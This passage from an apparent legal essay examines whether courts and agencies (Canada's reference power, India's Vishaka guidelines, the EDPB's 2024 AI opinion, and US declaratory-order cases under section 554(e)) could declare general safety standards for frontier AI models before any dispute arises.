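In Canada, the federal cabinet may refer important questions of law or fact to the Supreme Court under section 53 of the Supreme Court Act, including whether existing or proposed legislation is constitutional. Lawyers call these questions **references**. Provincial cabinets can refer questions to their own courts of appeal, and the losing side can then appeal to the Supreme Court.

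In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could secede unilaterally. Quebec refused to take part, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue the case for secession. The lawyer objected that judges should not answer speculative questions and that the reference power was unconstitutional. The court disagreed, reasoning that Canada's constitution does not confine judges to cases and controversies and does not separate the branches of government as strictly as the American one does.

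The Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally, but that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. The court thus set a general standard for an event that had not happened, though it left politicians to decide the most contentious point, what percentage would count as a clear majority.

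Canada's Supreme Court normally answers the questions that the cabinet refers to it, but it can decline. In *Reference re Same-Sex Marriage* (2004), it said it may decline when a question is too ambiguous or imprecise to answer accurately, or when the parties have not supplied enough information for a complete answer. In a 1980 reference on reforming the Senate, it left several questions unanswered because it lacked a factual context. In the marriage case, it declined one question because the government had already said it would change the law whatever the answer, and because couples had married in reliance on lower-court rulings.

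These grounds for refusal would separate fairly clearly the AI questions the court would answer from those it could decline. If the cabinet asked whether Parliament has the power to license frontier models, the court would probably answer, because the question concerns the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces. If the cabinet asked which test results make a model too dangerous to release, the justices could reasonably reply that they lacked the evidence to decide. The court's answers are formally only advice, but Canadian governments follow them as though they were judgments, so the justices have good reason to be careful.

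### General standards inside a case

The Supreme Court of India went much further in *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), without using any advisory power. The case followed the reported 1992 gang rape of Bhanwari Devi, a social worker who had tried to prevent a child marriage. The criminal case proceeded separately. Women's groups petitioned the Court to protect the constitutional rights of working women in general, because India had no law specifically against sexual harassment at work.

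The judges in effect wrote a law themselves. Their guidelines defined sexual harassment, made employers responsible for preventing it, and required complaints committees headed by a woman and with women as at least half their members. The court drew on an international convention against discrimination that India had ratified. It declared the guidelines binding law in all workplaces until Parliament legislated.

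The grievance was real, but the remedy covered millions of employers who had taken no part in the case. The French civil code forbids this kind of remedy, and Higgins's objection about absent parties also applies. The judges had two partial answers. India's government had agreed to the guidelines during the hearings, and the legislature could replace them at any time. The judges also asked the central and state governments to consider legislation so that private employers would observe the guidelines, which suggests they had some doubt about how far their own order would reach.

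The doubt was reasonable. In 2012 the court found that compliance was still poor and issued further directions, and Parliament did not pass a statute until 2013. But for sixteen years the guidelines gave Indian women a standard they would not otherwise have had. A court would find it harder to draft similar guidelines for frontier AI. Most people can understand what a complaints committee does, but an evaluation for biological weapons risk requires technical choices that the Indian judges did not have to make when they drew on a convention on discrimination.

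### A general opinion on AI models

The nearest existing example for AI comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the regulators that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Under Article 64(2) of the GDPR, a national authority, the board's chair or the European Commission may ask the board for an opinion on a matter of general application, even if nobody has complained about a particular company.

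Ireland's regulator used this power in 2024. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the regulator often has to deal with their AI products first. The EDPB adopted its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on December 17 of that year. According to Hunton's *EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data*, the Irish regulator raised four subjects: when an AI model counts as anonymous, whether a developer may rely on its "legitimate interest" to process personal data, what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data, and what follows if a developer trained a model on data unlawfully.

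The board answered the question on anonymity with a general test. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* calls this a high bar for developers. On legitimate interest, the board applied the GDPR's usual three steps. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it.

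The board left it to national authorities to apply these tests to particular models. They must consider every means someone would be reasonably likely to use to identify a person, and those means depend on how the developer built and released the model. Mondaq's *All I want for Christmas is…an EDPB opinion* explains that if a developer trained a model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, the developer may find it very difficult or even impossible to keep using it. For a separate company that deploys the model, much depends on whether it properly assessed the data protection implications beforehand.

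The Irish Data Protection Commission expected the opinion to help it in discussions with companies before they launch new models in the EU, and in handling complaints. So a regulator can use a general answer before any dispute arises over a particular model. The opinion is not binding, but if a national authority departs from it, Article 65 of the GDPR lets another authority concerned or the European Commission take the matter back to the board, which can then issue a binding decision.

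This is good evidence that a public body can set useful general tests for AI models without a dispute, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. The board was interpreting a detailed statute that already regulated personal data, and engineers can test whether a model reveals someone's address. There is no equally detailed law on how much help with a weapon a model may give.

### Could someone ask The Hague about AI?

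As of December 2026, no international court appears to have received a request for an opinion on AI safety. The UN General Assembly could request one, and it already treats AI as part of its work. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which *The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution* discusses.

The Assembly might ask what countries must do to prevent serious harm abroad from frontier models developed on their territory. The climate opinion concerned the environment, but the *Corfu Channel* principle is broader, and judges could use it to find a similar duty of due diligence. The United States and China would then have a duty to supervise their developers, look for evidence of danger, and perhaps warn other countries.

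Such an opinion would address governments and would affect developers only through national law. It probably wouldn't specify a compute threshold or a pass mark for an evaluation. The United States, where several leading developers are based, also recently voted against treating the court's climate opinion as authoritative.

### Why these bodies may answer

Each advisory body has a text that expressly allows it to answer abstract questions. The ICJ has its Statute and the UN Charter, Canada's Supreme Court has section 53, and the EDPB has Article 64. The judges in *Vishaka* had no such text and relied instead on a broad constitutional power to enforce fundamental rights. The advisory bodies show that answering abstract questions is compatible with serious legal work, but their example does not give an American federal judge the power to do the same.

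These texts also limit who may ask to bodies with some public responsibility for the question, such as a cabinet, a regulator or the General Assembly. This keeps a company from seeking a general ruling that suits it, but it also shuts out people who fear a disaster and cannot persuade an official body to act for them.

Finally, the answers are usually non-binding, which largely addresses the strongest objection to abstract rulings, that they unfairly bind absent parties. But a developer can then ignore an opinion until a legislature, a regulator or a court in a later case gives it force.

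## The case that agencies may declare general standards

Section 554(e) lets American federal agencies answer a question before a dispute arises, as other texts let the International Court of Justice and the European Data Protection Board do. Courts have also long allowed agencies to announce new policy while deciding individual cases. The argument for general declaratory standards combines these two powers. If an agency may make policy for an industry in a case about one company, and may open a case without a dispute, it should be able to declare a standard for the whole industry when the law is unclear.

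The courts have accepted much of this argument. In the leading cases, however, the agency was interpreting a statute that already regulated the industry, and its answer depended little on disputed technical facts.

### Why Article III does not bind agencies

Congress creates agencies under Article I, which deals with legislative power, so Article III's limit on the federal courts does not apply to them directly. In a 1979 case about natural gas, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, therefore held that an agency may issue an "advisory opinion or abstract declaration" without an actual controversy if a statute authorizes it to. The court cited section 554(e) as such a statute.

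The agency still lost the case. In late 1973 the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company was short of pipeline capacity and began cutting deliveries to some customers. It had stopped making these capacity-related cuts by September 1974, but the federal regulator continued its inquiry and in 1977 affirmed a finding that the practice was unlawful. By then the judges had no live dispute to review. But the regulator thought the company would risk criminal prosecution if it resumed the cuts, and the judges did not want to leave it under an unreviewed order, so they set the order aside. They suggested that rulemaking would serve the regulator well if it wanted a general standard for pipelines, because notice and comment would produce more opposing argument than a moot case.

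Article III's case-or-controversy requirement does not bind agencies, but it may limit judicial review of an order they had the authority to issue. Emily Bremer, the legal scholar whose research led to the Administrative Conference's 2015 recommendations, made this point in her *Draft Project Outline* (2015). An agency with the necessary statutory authority could declare a standard for AI models that nobody had yet built, but a developer that wanted to challenge the standard might have to wait until it caused some practical harm.

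### James Couzens's tax bill

Congress wrote section 554(e) because informal advice from agencies had proved unreliable. Goldner (1952), in *Declaratory Actions*, traces the demand for something more reliable to James Couzens, a large shareholder in the Ford Motor Company. Ford wanted to buy him out. Before the sale, its lawyer asked the federal tax commissioner what each share had been worth on March 1, 1913, because the taxable profit depended on that figure. The commissioner said $9,489.34. Couzens sold for about $30 million and paid about $8 million in tax.

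Almost six years later, a new commissioner decided that the shares had been worth only $3,547.84 each and demanded another $9.5 million. Couzens avoided the extra bill after long and expensive litigation, but the first commissioner's finding did not bind his successor or the office.

Congress gave taxpayers a partial remedy in 1938, when it let the tax authorities sign binding agreements about future transactions. In 1941 a committee appointed by the Attorney General proposed a similar device for agencies in general. Lubbers and Morant (2004), in *A Reexamination of Federal Agency Use of Declaratory Orders*, report that the proposal was meant to settle legal questions before anyone had to risk acting on their own reading of the law. Courts address the same problem with declaratory judgments.

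Goldner also saw a broader purpose that fits AI safety better. He argued that Congress had set up regulators largely to prevent harm. The Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, could decide in advance what rates were reasonable instead of waiting for someone to suffer damage. A binding ruling from the Federal Trade Commission on a proposed advertisement would take prevention further. But his example involves one advertiser showing the agency a particular advertisement, while a general AI standard would need to cover products that no one had shown the agency.

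### From formal hearings to written comments

For years the main obstacle to broad declaratory orders was procedural. The declaratory provision is part of section 554, which covers adjudications that some other statute requires an agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". The Attorney General's manual on the new act (Department of Justice, 1947) therefore concluded that agencies could issue declaratory orders only in those formal cases. Few matters qualified, and under the manual's reading it was not enough that a statute permitted a hearing or that an agency chose to hold one.

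The manual also noted that Congress exempted decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests, such as the grading of grain, because a hearing adds little to a skilled inspector's judgment. On that reading, an order certifying that a particular AI model had passed a safety test might fall outside the provision.

Kenneth Culp Davis, a leading administrative law scholar, soon objected. He imagined a radio station that wanted to refuse to broadcast a political speech but did not know whether the law allowed it. No statute clearly required a hearing on that question, so on the strict reading the station could get only non-binding advice. Davis thought the restriction was probably an accident of drafting.

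Lubbers and Morant show that the courts eventually reached the result he wanted. In *Texas v. United States* (1989), the judges approved a "paper hearing", in which the agency collected written comments and heard no live witnesses. In *Wilson v. A.H. Belo Corp.* (1996), another court rejected a direct argument that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to follow formal procedures.

*American Airlines v. Department of Transportation* (2000) gives the fullest treatment. A federal law banned most interstate flights from Love Field in Dallas but exempted planes carrying no more than 56 passengers. Several airlines proposed long flights on larger planes refitted with 56 seats, and the city of Fort Worth sued to stop them. The Department of Transportation invited written comments on the federal legal questions and then issued a declaratory order that largely favored the airlines. The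 court held that the department needed neither a trial-type hearing nor a rulemaking, partly because the order interpreted the rights of a small number of parties properly before the department.

Bremer concedes that the text and history of the act favor the older reading, so the modern one depends heavily on precedent. A developer opposing a declared AI standard would have some reason to argue for the older reading. But under current law, an agency can invite comments from a whole industry before issuing a declaratory order, which makes broad orders much more practical than they were in 1947.

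### Making policy in a single case

Agencies' freedom to make general policy in adjudication comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). While the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering a utility company's reorganization, the company's managers bought its shares. No rule forbade the purchases, but the Commission refused to let the managers profit from them, and the Supreme Court upheld that refusal. The Court said that the choice between a general rule and case-by-case decisions "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency", a passage the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Chisholm v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976).

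The Court reasoned that an agency will face problems it could not have foreseen, and may not know enough about a new problem to commit to a firm rule. This reasoning applies well to a fast-changing technology. But the Court also said that agencies should make policy through rules as far as possible.

*NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) extended the principle to an agency that was changing its position. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections, had to decide whether a company's buyers were managers and so fell outside the labor law's protection. A lower court thought the Board could depart from its earlier decisions on buyers only by making a rule. The Supreme Court held that the Board could decide the question in the case before it, even if the result affected policy and future cases. The Court added that relying on adjudication might sometimes be an abuse of discretion,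 but it did not define when.

In the baker's case, these decisions would let the permit agency adopt a new interpretation of "commercial carrier" while answering her petition, and then apply it in the florist's case. Bodies of regulation have developed this way. One example is the FCC's fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to discuss public issues and cover each side fairly. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) that a long series of rulings in particular cases had defined the doctrine's content.

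However, *Chenery* and *Bell Aerospace* both began with identified people and real events. They show that an agency may reach a general conclusion from a concrete case, but not that it may start with an abstract question. An agency needs section 554(e) to do that. Three later cases show what happens when an agency combines section 554(e) with its power to reach general conclusions.

### Equal time for candidates

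In *Chisholm*, the court had to decide whether the FCC could use a declaratory ruling to reverse its reading of an election law for every broadcaster. Under the Communications Act, a station that let one candidate use its airtime had to offer equal opportunities to the candidate's rivals. Congress exempted several kinds of news coverage in 1959, including live coverage of "bona fide news events". The FCC decided in 1962 that candidates' debates did not qualify for this exemption, and in 1964 that their press conferences did not either.

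Two petitions in 1975 asked the FCC to reconsider its position. The Aspen Institute, a policy organization, asked about debates. CBS asked about presidential press conferences because President Ford had announced his candidacy more than fifteen months before the election, and each press conference it broadcast in that time might entitle every rival for the Republican nomination to an equal opportunity to appear on air. Neither petition arose from a complaint about a particular broadcast.

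The FCC decided it could address the alleged misreading of the statute immediately, in a declaratory ruling. In September 1975 it reversed its earlier decisions. A station could now broadcast a debate organized by someone else, or a candidate's press conference, without having to give other candidates equal time, as long as it aired the event live, believed in good faith that the event was newsworthy, and showed no favoritism.

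Representative Shirley Chisholm and the National Organization for Women argued that the FCC could set such a standard for the future only through notice and comment. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, by two votes to one. The FCC had made its original interpretation through adjudication, so it could reverse that interpretation the same way. The challengers had also filed long comments on the petitions, and the majority thought a formal rulemaking would have delayed the result without improving it. Judge Wright dissented. He found the FCC's policy arguments fairly persuasive but thought it had overridden Congress and ignored required procedures.

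*Chisholm* is the best precedent for declaring a general standard without a concrete dispute. The standard was also more than a loose statement of opinion. In a later case that depended on it, the D.C. Circuit (1980) described it as a set of criteria for deciding whether a press conference was exempt, not an automatic exemption for all press conferences. But the FCC mainly had to work out what Congress had meant in 1959, which required statutory history rather than engineering data. Its ruling also relieved broadcasters of a duty, whereas an AI safety standard would impose one on developers.

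### Prepaid calling cards

The FCC did impose duties in the ruling that the D.C. Circuit reviewed in *Qwest Services Corp. v. FCC* (2007). The question was whether two new kinds of prepaid calling card provided a telecommunications service. If they did, the cards' providers had to pay local telephone companies for network access and contribute to a fund that supports universal telephone service.

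AT&T had started the proceeding in 2003 by asking about a card that played an advertisement before the call. While the FCC was considering the petition, AT&T mentioned two newer designs, one that carried calls using internet technology and another that offered callers a menu of information. In 2005 the FCC ruled on the card with the advertisement but declined to rule on the other two. It said it would open a rulemaking instead of trying to address every possible type of card through declaratory rulings.

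A year later, in *Regulation of Prepaid Calling Card Services* (2006), the FCC used a declaratory ruling after all. It classified both card designs as telecommunications services, regardless of who sold them. It applied the classification to past calls on the internet-based cards but not on the menu cards.

iBasis, which sold internet-based cards, argued that an order covering every card of a certain type must be a rule and therefore could not apply to the past. The D.C. Circuit answered that "There is no such general principle." Relying on *Bell Aerospace*, it held that most standards an agency could adopt by rule could also legitimately emerge from an adjudication, and that nothing about two discrete kinds of card required a rulemaking.

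The court also set aside the FCC's decision to exempt past calls made with the menu cards from the ruling, because an adjudication that clarifies existing law normally applies to earlier conduct too. An AI safety standard declared in the same way might therefore apply to models that developers had already released.

*Qwest* is strong authority that a declaratory ruling may cover a whole class of products, but the judges were uneasy about the procedure, which they called a "curious way of doing business". The FCC's original notice had not warned companies that a decision might apply to past calls. The judges said this would have been an extremely serious objection if iBasis had raised it properly instead of waiting until its final brief. A better-prepared AI developer would probably raise it in time.

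### A "generalized, global declaration"

In *Merchants Fast Motor Lines, Inc. v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1993), the Fifth Circuit reviewed an order that critics attacked as too general. Goods arrived in Texas from other states, spent some time in a warehouse, and then went by truck to customers elsewhere in Texas. The question was whether the truck trip still counted as interstate commerce, and therefore whether the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) or Texas regulated it.

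In reply to a 1991 inquiry from an association of Texas warehouse owners, the state regulator said that a shipment no longer counted as interstate if it reached Texas without instructions for delivery to another address in the state. It also said that it could penalize warehouses that broke its rules. The association then petitioned the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) for a declaratory order.

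The ICC collected comments and set out detailed facts. The shipper kept control of the goods throughout. About 70 percent of the freight followed past patterns of consumption in Texas, another 25 percent filled customers' orders, and most goods left the warehouse in less than 45 days. The ICC declared that, on those facts, the second journey was interstate. The order applied to any shipper whose business matched the description.

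Quoting a dissenting commissioner, state officials and trucking associations objected that the order was a "generalized, global declaration" affecting an unknown number of shippers, carriers and products. The Fifth Circuit upheld the order. Texas had threatened to regulate all shipments of this kind, so a ruling on one warehouse would not have removed the uncertainty.

The challengers also said that the evidence did not support some of the facts. The court replied that they had misunderstood the order, which only stated the legal consequences of the facts the warehouse owners had presented. The order would not protect anyone whose facts were different. The ICC admitted that some disputes, such as whether a shipper had really kept control, might need separate cases.

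The ICC's approach is probably the most useful example for an AI standard. An agency could describe a type of model, such as one that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and declare what an existing statute requires of its developer. It would not have to prove that any particular model fit the description, but it would leave the hardest question, which models fit, for later cases. The ICC was also responding to a real threat from a named regulator, and it said it might ordinarily hesitate to open such a broad proceeding.

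Another agency did hesitate to set a nationwide standard by order. In 2003 a national bank asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, whether the bank had to obey Georgia's new law on unfair lending. It also asked for a ruling that federal law displaced every state's real estate lending laws. Lubbers and Morant report that the Comptroller received 76 comments and declared that the Georgia law did not apply to real estate lending by that bank or any other national bank in Georgia. The Comptroller declined to issue the broader ruling in an order and opened a rulemaking on the question.

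### What Bremer and the Administrative Conference support

Bremer wanted agencies to use declaratory orders much more often. The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Agency Use of Declaratory Orders* (2015) reports her finding that only five agencies had formal procedures for issuing them, and only the FCC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission did so regularly. Agencies preferred informal advice because binding orders exposed them to review in court. She answered that courts had begun to review informal advice and declaratory orders in similar ways, so agencies gained little by staying informal. Agencies also no longer had to hold a formal hearing for every order. She thought agencies should sometimes issue orders on their own initiative, as the FCC had done to show how new rules would apply.

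The Administrative Conference of the United States largely adopted her proposals in December 2015. It argued that declaratory orders encourage companies to comply voluntarily, promote equal treatment, and keep officials informed about how an industry works. The last benefit could matter a great deal for frontier AI, since a regulator might learn about a risky product from a developer's petition before the product is released. The Conference also urged agencies to experiment with new uses of declaratory orders and to offer at least basic notice and comment, even in informal proceedings.

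Still, neither Bremer nor the Conference was arguing for industry-wide standards on abstract questions. In Notice & Comment's *The Agency Declaratory Judgment*, Bremer describes the declaratory order as a way to give "case-specific, non-coercive, legally binding advice". The Conference assumed narrow questions and specific, uncontested facts when it argued for gradual policymaking. The Federal Maritime Commission's practice, one of Bremer's models, is stricter. According to The Regulatory Review, the Commission refuses to issue an order when the critical facts are unstated, contested or subject to change. Facts about what future AI models can do are often unstated, contested and subject to change.

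Supporters could reply that narrow rulings are the best way to start with a new technology. In 2004 the FCC had four petitions about internet telephone calls and planned one broad rulemaking. Randolph May, a commentator whom Lubbers and Morant quote, predicted that this would bring years of uncertainty and too much regulation. He wanted the FCC to decide each petition narrowly. His argument has some force for AI, but it supports a series of limited rulings, not a comprehensive standard. Narrow rulings can also be slow. In 1995 a federal court asked the Environmental Protection Agency whether a certain compound counted as a "cyanide" under the Clean Water Act, and the agency took eight years to reply.

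The Conference's advice on deference is also out of date. It told agencies that courts usually deferred to the legal interpretations in declaratory orders, as in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013). In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. An agency may still choose a declaratory order over a rule, but it can no longer count on courts to treat its reading of the law as generously as the court in *Chisholm* treated the FCC's.

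### The freedom to refuse

An agency can declare a standard without a petition, but a petitioner can obtain a declaration only if the agency is willing to issue one. The drafters of section 554(e) added the words "in its sound discretion" in 1945. The D.C. Circuit's *Intercity Transportation Company v. United States* (1984) quotes a Senate committee document explaining that "sound discretion" meant discretion that courts could review. Agencies were not to issue ill-considered orders or arbitrarily withhold proper ones.

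In that case, a trucking company and its customer disagreed about which shipping category applied to cabinets for battery packs. The company asked the ICC for a declaratory order, and the ICC refused three times. It explained that it had too many such disputes to settle them all and would save declaratory proceedings for questions that mattered to the whole industry. The court held that it could review the refusal but upheld it because the ICC had given a rational explanation. The court added that a policy of never issuing declaratory orders might well be an abuse of discretion.

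Even a party that wins its case may not get a declaratory ruling. In a dispute over silica dust at a Colorado mine, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) found that the citations against the operator should be permanently dismissed but refused to issue a declaratory ruling. An appeals court upheld that refusal in 1983.

A group worried about frontier AI could therefore petition an agency and expect a reasoned reply, though the agency might not answer its question. The ICC favored issues of industry-wide importance, so the breadth of the question would help the petition under that approach. An agency that followed the Federal Maritime Commission's approach would have good reason to deny the petition, because the facts are disputed and changing.

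## The case that a general declaratory order is really a rule

An agency that answers a broad petition with a declaratory order faces the objection that the order is really a rule. If declaratory orders could replace rules, agencies could skip notice and comment whenever they liked.

Judges have sympathized with this objection more often than they have acted on it. The fullest discussion comes from the Fifth Circuit, which had upheld the "generalized, global declaration" about Texas warehouses nineteen years earlier.

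### Ninety days for an antenna

Wireless companies need local permission to put up towers and antennas. In 1996 Congress left these zoning decisions to state and local governments but required them to act on each request "within a reasonable period of time". It did not say how long that was. A company that thought a town had failed to act could sue.

In 2008 CTIA, the wireless companies' trade association, asked the FCC for a declaratory ruling that would set limits of 45 days for some applications and 75 days for others, and treat an application as granted once the time ran out. The FCC published notice of the petition, collected comments and ruled in November 2009 that a reasonable period was presumptively 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for everything else. A town that took longer could still try to persuade a court that the delay was reasonable.

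The FCC turned down CTIA's request to treat applications as granted when local governments missed the deadline, because Congress had left remedies to the courts. It also refused to override local laws that required a special exemption from zoning rules for every antenna. CTIA had not challenged any particular law, and the FCC thought the issue needed "the factual context of specific cases". So the FCC gave a nationwide answer to one of CTIA's questions but considered another too abstract for a declaratory ruling.

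### "Classic rulemaking"

The city of Arlington, Texas, argued that the time limits were a rule and that the FCC had adopted them without the required procedure. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2012), Judge Priscilla Owen accepted much of this argument but still ruled against the city.

She first asked what kind of proceeding the FCC had held. A court looks at how the agency describes its action and at what the action produced. The description carries significant weight, but an agency cannot avoid notice and comment merely by relabeling a rule. The FCC had called its decision a declaratory ruling and issued it under a regulation derived from section 554(e), which is part of the law on adjudication. The Fifth Circuit had treated earlier rulings of this kind as informal adjudications, and it did the same with this one.

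But an agency can hold a genuine adjudication and still abuse its discretion by choosing that procedure, and the judges had "serious doubts" about the FCC's choice. Its time limits applied to every state and local government in the country, rather than settling a dispute between particular parties.

Owen compared two cases in which the Fifth Circuit had let an agency set policy through adjudication. The order in *American Airlines*, the Love Field case, had concerned only a few parties. In *Mobil Exploration v. FERC* (1989), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission used an application from a company that had taken over a gas-producing property to give all such successors one year to obtain a new certificate. The court allowed this partly because the deadline was a minor procedural requirement that would affect fewer than 250 large producers.

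*Mobil* is the closer comparison because it also concerned a deadline that applied well beyond one applicant. But the gas deadline arose from a real application, and it covered a few hundred producers, far fewer than the number of U.S. governments with power over zoning.

The court accepted that an agency may use section 554(e) to "remove uncertainty" even when no two parties are in conflict, and that *Qwest* and *Chisholm* suggest an agency may interpret the law in general terms for the future. In Owen's view, however, those cases answered concrete, narrow questions, with an immediate effect on specific situations. After *Chisholm*, a station knew whether it could broadcast a debate, whereas under the FCC's guidance a town that took 100 days to decide on a new antenna for an old tower would not know whether it had broken the law until a court ruled. She wrote that the guidance was "utterly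 divorced from any specific application of the statute" and called it "classic rulemaking."

The effect of the 90-day limit was uncertain because the FCC had let towns argue that they needed longer. A rigid deadline would have had a more immediate effect, so this part of the reasoning has the awkward consequence that an agency could make its order look less like a rule by making it stricter.

### Why the city lost anyway

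The court still declined to decide whether the FCC had abused its discretion. It also left open the FCC's fallback argument that the time limits, even if they were a rule, only interpreted the statute and so did not need notice and comment. The judges could avoid both questions because they thought any error was harmless. The passage about "classic rulemaking" is therefore a warning to agencies rather than a holding that binds later courts.

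Under the harmless-error rule, a party challenging an agency's procedure must normally show that the mistake caused prejudice. The FCC's Federal Register notice of CTIA's petition had mentioned the request for specific time limits, and more than sixty cities, towns and villages had commented. Owen found no argument in the cities' case that the FCC had not already considered. Sending the ruling back because the notice announced a petition for a declaratory ruling instead of a proposed rule would have been "an empty formality". A new rule must also normally wait 30 days before it takes effect, but the FCC had given towns extra time to deal with pending applications, and the cities could not show that they had needed more.

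The cities also lost on due process. They argued that CTIA should have delivered its petition to the towns whose delays had prompted it. The court replied that the FCC had not judged any town's conduct, so the ruling was in this respect more like a rulemaking, and a public notice was enough. The court thus treated the ruling as an adjudication when the cities asked for rulemaking procedures, but as something like a rulemaking when they asked for the notice that parties to an adjudication receive. An AI developer who challenged a general order could lose both arguments in the same way.

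The Supreme Court affirmed in 2013, but it considered only whether courts should defer to an agency's view of the limits of its own power, not whether the FCC should have made a rule.

### Pine trees and flagpoles

Local governments did better in a later case about the same industry. A 2012 law requires them to approve modifications to an existing wireless tower or base station that do not "substantially change" its physical dimensions. The FCC defined that phrase in 2014, after notice and comment. In 2019 CTIA and another trade association asked the FCC for several clarifications, which it issued in a declaratory ruling in June 2020. Local governments and associations representing about 780 municipalities challenged the ruling in court.

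In *League of California Cities v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit took a different approach from *City of Arlington*. For most of the clarifications, it asked whether the FCC's new statement was consistent with the agency's 2014 rules, not how many towns the statement affected or whether it arose from a dispute. A statement that explains what existing law means is an **interpretive rule**, which an agency may issue without notice and comment. A statement that changes the law is a **legislative rule**, which has the force of law and requires notice and comment.

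Most of the ruling survived:

- A town has 60 days to decide whether a request qualifies for automatic approval. The clock starts once the company has taken the first step in the town's process and submitted documents showing that the request qualifies.
- A company may add an antenna above an existing one if the gap between them is no more than 20 feet. The new antenna's own height does not count toward the 20 feet.
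- The limit of four new equipment cabinets applies to each request, not to all requests combined, and a small device with a protective cover is not a cabinet.
- A town that relies on a condition in an earlier approval must have evidence that it imposed the condition at the time. The challengers called this retroactive, but the court held that it only governs what a town must prove today.

The court struck down the part about disguised towers. Under the 2014 rules, a change was substantial if it would "defeat the concealment elements" of a structure. In 2020 the FCC said that concealment elements were only the features that make a structure look like something else, such as a pine tree, a flagpole or a chimney. Suppose a town had approved a tower disguised as a pine on condition that it stay hidden behind a row of real pines. Under the FCC's 2020 reading, a company could raise the tower above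 the real trees as long as it still looked like a pine.

The court held that "conceal" ordinarily includes keeping something out of sight. San Francisco, for instance, requires some rooftop equipment to sit back from the building's edge, where people on the sidewalk cannot see it. The FCC had narrowed its own rule while claiming to explain it. The court struck down this clarification and a related one about which conditions of approval a town could still enforce.

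Consistency is a less exact test than it sounds. Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would also have struck down the clarification about the 60-day clock. He and the majority both found the 2014 text unambiguous but read it differently.

As in the Texas case, the FCC argued that the comments it had received made any error harmless. More than 70 local governments and organizations had submitted over 650 pages. Both courts treated an error as harmless if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the result, but the Ninth Circuit could not conclude that here. The FCC had not indicated in its notice which of the requested changes, if any, it might adopt. It first gave the public only 19 days to comment after the notice appeared in the Federal Register, and later added two weeks. When it released a draft in May 2020, it refused requests for more time, although towns were dealing with the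 pandemic. Two of its commissioners dissented.

The two courts also disagree about how much it should matter whether challengers have a new argument. The Fifth Circuit counted the lack of one against the cities. The Ninth Circuit, quoting the D.C. Circuit, thought that an agency could ignore the rulemaking procedure almost at will if challengers had to produce an argument that nobody had made informally. The Ninth Circuit's position is better suited to a technical subject, because the most useful comments are often about the details of a draft, and nobody can write them until the agency has published one.

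According to a footnote in the same opinion, a statement that is consistent with earlier rules may still be a legislative rule if the agency would have no adequate basis for enforcement without it. That point could matter more for AI than the outcome. The FCC had detailed regulations to interpret, but an agency that found a duty to test frontier models in a broad, older statute would have much less to rely on. A developer could then argue that the order itself created the duty.

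### A requirement that skipped the parties

The idea that an agency cannot make rules while claiming only to decide cases goes back to a dispute about union elections. In 1966 the National Labor Relations Board was considering complaints from unions that had lost votes at two companies, one of them Excelsior Underwear. The companies had refused to give the unions a list of workers' names and addresses. The Board invited selected employers' groups and unions to argue the point, then announced that employers would have to supply such a list before every election. It exempted the two companies and applied the requirement only to elections arranged more than 30 days later.

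The manufacturer Wyman-Gordon refused to hand over its list, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co* (1969). Justice Fortas, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that the Board had made a rule in *Excelsior* without following the Administrative Procedure Act. The Board had not published the requirement in the Federal Register or notified the public generally, and it had not even applied the requirement to the companies in that case. Agencies may announce policies while deciding cases, but the public does not have to obey them as rules. Wyman-Gordon still had to produce the list, because the Board had separately ordered it to.

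Three other justices agreed with the result but thought the Board had acted properly in *Excelsior*. Justice Black, writing for them, complained that Fortas's approach would free the Board from any judicial control over its procedures, because it could announce a rule improperly and then enforce it against one company after another. The last two justices dissented because they thought the rule was invalid and the order was therefore invalid too. Although six justices therefore believed that the Board had broken the law in *Excelsior*, the company still lost.

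Readers have drawn different conclusions from this split. The Administrative Conference's *Facilitating the Use of Rulemaking by the NLRB* (1991) cites the case for the proposition that the Board cannot use adjudication to avoid the rulemaking procedure when it makes a general rule. Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law's Chenery II Doctrine*, express "some measure of bafflement" about what Fortas meant.

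The Board's requirement had the main features of an abstract declaratory standard, although the Board was not using section 554(e). It was general, applied only to the future, and did not bind the parties to the case. On Fortas's reasoning, an AI developer could ignore a testing standard announced in this way until the agency ordered that developer to comply. That protection might not last long, because once the Board had named Wyman-Gordon in an order, the company could not avoid the order by showing that the rule behind it was invalid.

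### Repossessed cars

In the early 1980s the Ninth Circuit set aside a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order largely because it was too general, even though the order came out of an ordinary case against a real company. According to Judge Goodwin's (1982) opinion in *Ford Motor Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, an Oregon dealership, Francis Ford, repossessed cars from customers who fell behind on their loans. It credited each customer with the car's wholesale value, deducted overhead and lost profits, then sold the car at retail and kept the difference. The FTC found this unfair and ordered the dealership to stop.

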